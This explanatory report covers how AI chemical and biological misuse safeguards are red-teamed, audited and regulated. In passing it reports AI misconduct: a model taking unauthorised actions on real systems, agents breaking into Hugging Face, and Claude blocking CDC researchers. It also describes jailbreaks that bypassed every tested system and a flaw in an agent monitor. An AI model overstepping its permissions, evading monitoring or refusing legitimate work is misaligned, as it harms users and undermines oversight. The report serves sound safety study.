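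The American centre evaluated what OpenAI's models could do in fields including chemistry and biology, but the red-teaming that OpenAI describes concerned the security of ChatGPT agent. The centre found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This work provides no evidence about whether the agent would help someone make a weapon. Neither company gave a separate result for chemical misuse.

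The British team looked for weaknesses in repeated rounds, with OpenAI strengthening the safeguards after each one and the two meeting about once a week. Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers during critical phases. Months of such testing probably reveal more than the week or so that many outside evaluators get. However, a team that has spent months suggesting repairs is partly judging its own advice when it assesses the final product.

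### What reaches the public

Most of these details come from the companies. In a statement that month, NIST (2025) referred readers to the two companies' posts for the security improvements. The UK AI Security Institute did the same in a short notice, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute said its work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

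The second purpose gives companies a reason to cooperate, since a developer will probably share more with testers who report faults privately than with testers who publish a grade. But the public then learns only that OpenAI fixed a number of weaknesses, not how serious they were or whether any remained. Even the institute's overall judgement, that the collaboration had substantially strengthened the safeguards, reached the public in OpenAI's words.

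That December, the UK AI Security Institute published its own results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests. The report combines results across systems, does not name the models in its safeguard comparisons, and withholds the details of high-risk tasks. Naming the weakest product would show people seeking to misuse AI which one to use. It would also let customers avoid that product and put pressure on its developer, neither of which happens under the present arrangement.

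In the United States, even general results became harder to get. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Trump administration officials told the American centre in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the senator raised the reports with two White House officials and argued that the ability to evaluate advanced AI would only become more important.

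The centre has continued to publish some work. NIST lists work on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and on the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three are open-weight models, which outsiders can download and test. Government testers add more when they examine a closed American model, because few other people can test it without its safeguards.

### Access in 2026

The British institute lost early access to some models in September. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Ticong notes that testing after release can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before anyone uses the product.

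The reason for the decision is unclear. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which the institute did test. During those computer-security tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on real systems, and Anthropic then paused some outside security evaluations. A developer has a legitimate interest in how safely outsiders handle a model with its protections off, but it could also use that interest as an excuse to avoid an unwelcome tester.

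Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

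The companies had released all three models on 22 September, so the institute could presumably use the public versions. But it would have had no access to the unprotected models or the inner workings of the filters. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration dropped the request within weeks.

In November, the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's. The committee listed the lack of legal powers to demand access as one of ten gaps in British policy.

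The American centre has a different weakness. Government testers do not need a vendor's money, but their superiors may have political reasons to want good news about American companies or bad news about foreign ones. Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story about concerns over the centre's independence. Outsiders also had trouble learning the terms of the tests. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September.

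### Minutes or hours

The British institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for every developer and would not show improvement, so the institute also measures how long an expert takes to find a working jailbreak.

The institute's best-known comparison covers two systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Bypassing the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did.

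Long searches are also easier to detect. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance of getting the user banned. Someone who needs 10 attempts will keep the account about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but someone who needs 300 will keep it only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). OpenAI similarly argues that, by the end of its own tests, finding a universal method set off so many warnings that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. That conclusion assumes that someone acts on the warnings and that a banned user can't open another account.

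The hours also measure how long it takes to find a method, which is much longer than it takes to use one. Once someone publishes a method, everyone else can skip the search. The 10-minute result was that fast because someone had already found the method. How quickly a developer learns of a published method and blocks it may therefore matter as much as the original seven hours of searching.

The figure of 40 is also less precise than it looks. Imagine two equally strong safeguards, and an expert whose chance of success is the same in every minute of the search. If the expert tries each safeguard once, the probability that the second search takes at least *k* times as long as the first is

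*1 ÷ (1 + k)*

For *k* = 40, that is one in 41. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, especially since the two searches needed such different methods. But with only one search for each system, the true ratio could easily be 10 or 150. Repeating the searches with several experts would narrow the range, but it would take many more hours of work from people who are scarce.

The seven-hour result for biological misuse does not show that chemical safeguards are strong. The UK AI Security Institute compared biological requests with "non-biological" ones as a group and gave no separate time for chemical weapons. It describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas and found jailbreaks much more easily elsewhere. Some monitoring models cover only one kind of misuse, so a developer can have a strong biological filter and a weak chemical one. Even within a single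 category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

A more capable model is not necessarily better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it. A model's intelligence is therefore weak evidence of its safety, even if the vendor cites it as such.

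The institute also warns that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to danger, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. This is consistent with its finding that answers obtained by jailbreak were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, since a model without safeguards also makes mistakes.

The institute argues that better safeguards on the most capable models are worth paying for even if every safeguard eventually fails, because they give governments and other defenders time to prepare. That time is limited, since the cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall and others will eventually offer the same ability with weaker safeguards or none. The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it, which no test of a model can measure.

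### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report failures, under rules it sets. Anthropic says public bounties draw many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses. Bounties and government tests can therefore complement each other.

A bounty's scope limits what its results can show. For example, Anthropic's public challenge mainly tested whether one method could get past the company's filters on all eight questions about chemical weapons. That test is less relevant to someone who needs only one answer to misuse the model.

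Rewards affect how hard people try to break a safeguard. In Anthropic's challenge, four of the 339 people who got past the first question succeeded completely (about 1.2%). If a bounty pays $10,000 for a complete success and a participant has the same odds, the expected payment is $118, or about $2.40 an hour for someone who puts in 50 hours, the average for the four who succeeded. Some people would take part for the challenge or the prestige, but most skilled professionals could earn far more elsewhere. If nobody wins a bounty, the safeguard may be strong or the prize may be too small.

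Companies also have good reason to make participants keep their methods secret, at least until a fix is ready, but withholding the results permanently is harder to justify. If a vendor advertises a bounty without revealing how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded, outsiders learn only that the vendor was willing to pay people to find flaws.

### Tests without the vendor's help

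Some testers work without asking the vendor's permission or accepting its rules. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and obtained information about biological weapons. Cisco sells products for protecting companies' AI systems, so it benefits when customers believe that built-in safeguards are inadequate. Its general conclusion is still credible, because the British institute, which has nothing to sell, also found a way past every system it tested.

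A test like this can overstate the danger if it counts any answer on a forbidden subject as a success. Suppose testers get answers to 80 of 100 requests, and experts find that only half of the answers are correct and that one in five of the correct ones goes beyond an ordinary textbook. The reported success rate would be 80%, but only eight answers might matter. Expert review is expensive, and a company without specialists in chemical or biological weapons may not be able to do it. The results of such reviews can be worrying. Constantin also reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade in 2025, and that biology experts judged some responses "dangerously accurate".

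Test results also depend on how testers access the model. Software developers often use an API, which may lack some of the public chatbot's protections. A failure found through the API is real, but it may not occur in the product that most people use.

Uninvited tests can also understate the danger. The testers usually have little time, may lose their accounts and have no unprotected model for comparison. They also can't see how close a blocked request came to getting through, whereas the government teams could see this from Anthropic's filter scores. Someone who spent months trying to misuse the product might get considerably further than these testers.

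Neither kind of red-teaming measures how often a safeguard blocks legitimate work. According to Constantin, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A vendor that responds to every red-team finding by tightening its filters will look better in the next exercise but block more legitimate work.

### What a red team can prove

Red-teamers can prove that a failure exists. If they get one dangerous answer and an expert confirms it, the vendor can no longer claim that its product always blocks such requests. No number of unsuccessful attempts can prove the opposite. If a team makes *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% standard, is approximately

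*3 ÷ n*

After a red team fails 300 times, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a misuser who made 100 similar attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That limit applies only to attempts like the team's, and a misuser may try something else. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. The number of hours is a measure of effort, but the testers could still have missed whole types of attack.

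A count of the weaknesses found is just as hard to interpret, because a dozen could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and solve it by catching fish twice and checking how many turn up both times. For two teams working separately, the estimate is

*total weaknesses ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both*

If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16 and missed about four. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 60, and the teams have missed about 40. Two governments tested Anthropic's filters, but the company gave examples of what they found and no counts. The teams also worked together, which would make their findings overlap more than if they had searched separately. The estimate also tends to be too low, because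 a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

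## Proposed standards for reporting and auditing safeguard tests

A red team's failure to break a filter means little to readers who don't know how many attempts the team made, which version it tested or who set the rules. Vendors mostly decide how much of this to publish. Researchers have proposed common standards, some for what vendors should disclose and others for what they should let outsiders inspect.

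### What STREAM would have a vendor disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for the part of a system card that reports chemical and biological benchmarks. The team included people from GovAI, METR and SecureBio. Its three lead authors each drafted a version, merged the drafts, and revised the result after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

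| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The kind of misuser the test concerns; which scores would suggest danger or safety; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the scoring method; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation (bringing out what the model can do) | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the methods used to get the best performance |
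| Performance | 3 | The average or best score; the margin of error; the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How people scored on the same test, and how the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion; the results that would have changed it; any notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, or half a point if it meets only the stated minimum for that criterion. The minimum for the sample question criterion is one question and its answer, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the question is typical of the test.

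The criterion on scores is probably the most demanding. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer that commits in advance to a threshold of 60%. The developer will treat a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, and a higher score as a reason to test further. The expert baseline on WMDP-Chem could not serve as such a threshold, because even small models now score above it.

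Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three system cards against the checklist: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were published before STREAM and were among the most detailed available. Some criteria are alternatives (for example, a developer describes either human graders or an automated one), which leaves 23 to score. At least one card received full credit for eight of these. For another eight, the best card received half credit, and no card received any credit for the remaining seven. A card that combined the best score on each criterion would receive 12 points out of 23.

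Real accounts of individual tests scored worse. Anthropic's best account at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. None of the cards included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the team then sent its judgements to the companies for comment.

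Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks one right answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation later, but someone who read only the system card had little reason to suspect that o3 had improved.

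The cards also covered very little chemistry. Reed and colleagues list a dozen tests and describe only WMDP as covering it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritised biology and included no chemical tests, either by the company or by outsiders. STREAM does not deduct points for tests a developer never ran, so a thorough account of those evaluations could in principle earn full marks, even though the standard's name includes "ChemBio". But the developer would have to say which threats each test concerned, so a careful reader could notice that chemical tests were missing.

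McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. STREAM measures reporting quality, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully. It also covers only benchmarks of dangerous capabilities and leaves out red-teaming, which provides much of the evidence on whether safeguards work.

### GovAI's common standard for safeguards

GovAI turned to safeguards in a report published in June 2026, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Its starting point is that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare, or how they should strengthen as models improve. The seven recommendations concern biology, but most would also work for chemistry:

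| What the developer should do | Would it carry over to chemistry? |
|---|---|
| 1. Report results on shared benchmarks by category of risk, with the false alarm rate on harmless requests | Only once someone builds a chemical counterpart to BioTIER |
| 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do | Yes; Anthropic published similar figures from its 2025 challenge on chemical weapons |
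| 3. Report on each major deployment of a model separately | Yes |
| 4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift increases within a capability tier | Yes, but it needs a good measure of chemical uplift |
| 5. Report how it reassesses and updates safeguards after new findings | Yes |
| 6. Offer trusted access to vetted researchers as models become more capable | Yes, though deciding who qualifies may be harder |
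| 7. Add other oversight if trusted users get looser restrictions | Yes |

The third recommendation could have helped expose the gap in Anthropic's biological filters, but only if the company had thought to list its contractor platforms as a deployment.

The fourth is needed because capability tiers are broad. OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra as High, although it released them 15 months apart. If the required safeguards depend only on the tier, a developer can keep the same protection while the model behind it becomes much more useful to a misuser. A simple way to express the problem is

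*help given to misusers = harmful requests × share answered × help per answer*

If a new model's answers are twice as helpful and the number of harmful requests stays the same, a product that used to answer 4% of those requests can now answer only 2% without giving misusers more help in total. The better model may also attract more misusers, and then even 2% would be too high. For chemistry, the hard part is measuring the help per answer. The 16-point gain in the DualChem study is a start, but it came from graduates and is difficult to interpret.

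Trusted access could be more awkward in chemistry than in biology because the legitimate users are more varied. A university biologist who works with dangerous viruses usually has an institution and a biosafety committee to vouch for them, but a chemist with a good reason to ask about toxic compounds might work for a paint manufacturer or a two-person consultancy that has no such committee.

GovAI also sketches how a developer could combine its test results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of misuser. Current tests focus on the model, so the report lists questions about access controls and account monitoring that evaluators would have to answer first. A composite level would be easy for a buyer to understand, but it could hide a weak safeguard among several strong ones, much as BioTIER's single safety score hides how often a model refuses the most dangerous requests.

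### Auditing and its levels of assurance

Under either proposal, the vendor could still be the only party describing its product. Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone cannot justify trust, because many important details are rightly confidential, interpreting them takes expertise, and companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. An auditor could read a confidential list of the requests that a chemical filter fails to block, judge how serious the gaps are, and publish only the judgement.

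Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The comparison matters because a company could pass the first check by claiming very little. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

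The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors can speak mainly about a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
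- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking less for granted and examining more of the company. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Auditors get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. Their access can include the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. A few members of the audit team might read especially sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them.

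The contractor gap at Anthropic suggests how audits of a filter could differ by level. An AAL-1 auditor might test the filter thoroughly but accept the company's account of where it runs. An AAL-2 auditor would have more reason to check that account against internal records, and more access to them. Neither could be sure of detecting deliberate falsification of those records by the company, which AAL-4 is meant to address.

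Because AI products change so often, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

An audited vendor would still need to publish figures that are safe to disclose, such as its false alarm rate. In financial reporting, companies publish their accounts and auditors check them against private records. A vendor could similarly publish a STREAM-style report and let an auditor confirm it.

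### Assessors inside the company

Under GovAI's September 2026 proposal, by Charnock and colleagues, the assessors would work in the developer's offices with the same access as employees in similar roles. They could test internal systems, question staff and read internal records. They could also compare these sources, for example by asking an engineer whether a monitoring system works the way a policy document describes.

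In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity and leave it unmonitored. METR said the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The trial did not concern chemistry, but a software setting also caused the gap in Anthropic's biological filters. An assessor with similar access would have had a fair chance of finding that gap.

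Access can still fall short, as it did in a second assessment, at OpenAI. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days there investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay permanently, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and would have to say publicly which recommendations it will follow. Assessors would raise serious concerns first with a senior employee responsible for safety, then with the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases with the government.

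Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments whose minimum scope excludes chemical safeguards. They start with risks from a company's own use of AI, which they consider urgent and especially hard to assess from outside, and want the assessments to extend to other areas later.

### Objections and replies

The burden on developers is a minor objection to STREAM but a serious one to embedded assessment. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also supply a three-page template, which they hope will save developers time. Embedded assessors need vetting, equipment, supervision and the attention of busy staff. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies already do much of this for new employees, and that standard contracts would reduce the work. They also note that OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research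 after the Hugging Face incident. This shows how expensive a failure can be, but an embedded assessor might not have prevented it.

The proposals are also designed for much larger companies than some of those selling chemical safeguards. Lunai Bioworks could fill in a checklist for Sentinel, but it could hardly host a permanent inspector on its small research budget.

A shortage of qualified chemists may be harder to overcome than a shortage of money. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant. A similar arrangement at 15 AI developers, with two chemical weapons specialists at each, would require 30 people with security vetting, some knowledge of AI and no close ties to the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms subcontract or form consortia when they lack expertise, and that an accreditation programme certify specialists. Charnock and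 colleagues expect growing demand to attract more evaluators. Both positions are reasonable for evaluators in general, but chemical weapons experts take many years to train, and subcontracting and consortia would only share the existing experts among auditors.

Any audit of chemical safeguards also risks leaking dangerous material. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote testing, because assessors can use the company's computers and take nothing away. The company can also screen their notes, although too much control over these would undermine the assessors' independence.

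In August 2026, AVERI, the organisation where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini using a method meant to protect both sides' secrets. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google never saw AVERI's questions, AVERI never saw the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The same approach could let a chemist test a filter with hazardous items that the vendor must not see, or let Lunai protect its model from a tester. But outsiders still had to trust Google for part of the process. AVERI also gave its results to Google confidentially, so the public learned that the method worked but did not get a safety score.

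Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them, and the risk grows if a company can choose among several auditors. If each auditor independently has a 30% chance of passing a weak filter, a company that can try three and publish the best result has about a 66% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.7³). Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable result. They also want research into other ways of paying for audits, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms. Charnock and colleagues add that assessors could rotate, or have colleagues outside the company review their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each company to embed several organisations and let them publish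 their disagreements.

These measures would help, but the strongest ones need someone with the power to impose them. Charnock and colleagues mention that an exit clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part. It would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment, so readers could at least count the missing reports. Their final recommendation, however, calls for guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

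A remaining risk is that companies will comply only on paper. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as how the developer built the test, with specific ones, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and funding public studies of audit quality. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For a chemical filter, the claim might be that it runs on every route to the model and misses no more than a stated share of hazardous requests.

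### Who has adopted what

Adoption is mostly voluntary, though some laws now impose requirements. STREAM's published scores for the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro system cards don't measure its uptake, because the cards predate it. Later comparisons of companies use other criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and work with various external testers. The industry is also developing its own approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers covers evaluations of biological risk, and the forum's report on third-party assessments supports them "where appropriate", with the developer choosing their timing and depth.

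SecureBio already follows AEF-1, the standard for outside assessments, and the test of Gemini put some of the auditing proposal into practice.

Embedded assessment has spread fastest. Anthropic is working with SecureBio as an evaluator, in addition to METR and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both describe the access as more limited than promised.

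Two of the pilots have published terms. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither pilot covers chemical misuse.

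Work on common methods for testing dangerous scientific capabilities is also concentrating on biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group with Concordia AI to improve tests of biological capability. The group's members come from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States.

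## Laws and official commitments on outside checks and false claims

Most standards for reporting and auditing are voluntary, but governments can require companies to let outsiders check their safeguards, or punish them for claims they can't support. AI laws in Europe and California deal mainly with checks and disclosure, and cover only the largest models. Older American rules on advertising and share sales cover claims made by companies of any size.

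### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can designate other models, and says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is included. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission's examples of systemic risk include lowering the barriers to chemical or biological weapons.

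The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act does not require outside testing. That expectation comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, while others must show this in another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

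Signatories must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Chemical and biological threats share a category, as they do in OpenAI's framework, so a developer could write a long assessment of that category with very little about chemistry in it.

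The code also commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one. Both exemptions could weaken checks on chemical safeguards. The first relies partly on comparing benchmark scores, and public chemistry benchmarks provide little information about the newest models. The second is reasonable in itself, but so few chemical weapons specialists are available to test AI that a developer might often qualify for it.

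After release, signatories are also supposed to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with both could compare what the model is able to answer with what the product allows it to answer. The EU's AI Office receives a full report on each model, while the public gets at most a summary describing the results and safeguards in general terms.

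GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the EU's rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Methods and baselines differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Evaluations have also focused more on the standard public product than on other means of access, such as trusted access programmes. The same criticisms apply to chemistry, where developers publish fewer tests.

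The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. As The Next Web reported that month, it can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is

*the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover*

The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. These powers go further than anything in the code because they allow outside testing even when the developer objects.

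### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

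The law does not require developers to involve outside evaluators. A developer that used none could say so and still comply, though the admission might embarrass it. Developers also do not have to publish evaluators' findings in full. They may redact text to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

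SB 53 counts expert-level help with chemical weapons as a catastrophic risk, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Help with a poisoning that killed ten people would not meet that threshold.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, for false statements as well as missing documents. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that wrote "our filter runs on every route to the model" without having checked might therefore face a fine, even though no one had required it to let an outsider verify this.

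*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies verify the claims. It also says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. That understates a serious gap, since the state has much more power to collect statements about chemical safeguards than ability to test them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report discloses that some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

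Sofi (2026) makes a sharper criticism in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, arguing that neither SB 53, nor the EU's AI Act, nor New York's law specifically addresses the weapons evaluations that AI companies run internally. This is slightly too strong, because both SB 53 and the European code name chemical weapons. But Sofi's main point is right, because none of these laws requires a company to submit its chemical test results to a body with expertise in chemical weapons. The confidential report that signatories of the European code send to the AI Office comes closest.

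### The White House Accord

The American federal government has so far preferred pledges. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which some accounts list under the name of its AI business, xAI. As Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

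- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

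On paper, the third layer amounts to an outside evaluation of safeguards and explicitly includes chemistry. The accord creates no legal requirement, but Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

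The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. At the start of January, outsiders will be able to check at most whether each company has announced an auditor. The auditors may also start work before the companies have settled their standards.

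The accord also does not define who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the gap is visible in the accord's text. An auditor with no chemists could confirm that a chemical-misuse filter exists, that staff review its warnings and that the board receives reports, without finding out whether the filter recognises a dangerous request.

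### Too small for the AI laws

A small company that sells a molecule filter, as Lunai Bioworks does with Sentinel, would probably fall outside all three of these arrangements. It has not signed the accord, and its product is neither general-purpose nor anywhere near the size thresholds. A common rule of thumb for training a transformer is

*operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

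where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a vendor trains a filter with 100 million parameters once through 550 million chemical structures, each about 50 tokens long. That takes roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 600,000 times below the European threshold and six million times below California's. With ten times as many parameters and 100 passes through the data, the filter would still be about 600 times too small for the European rule.

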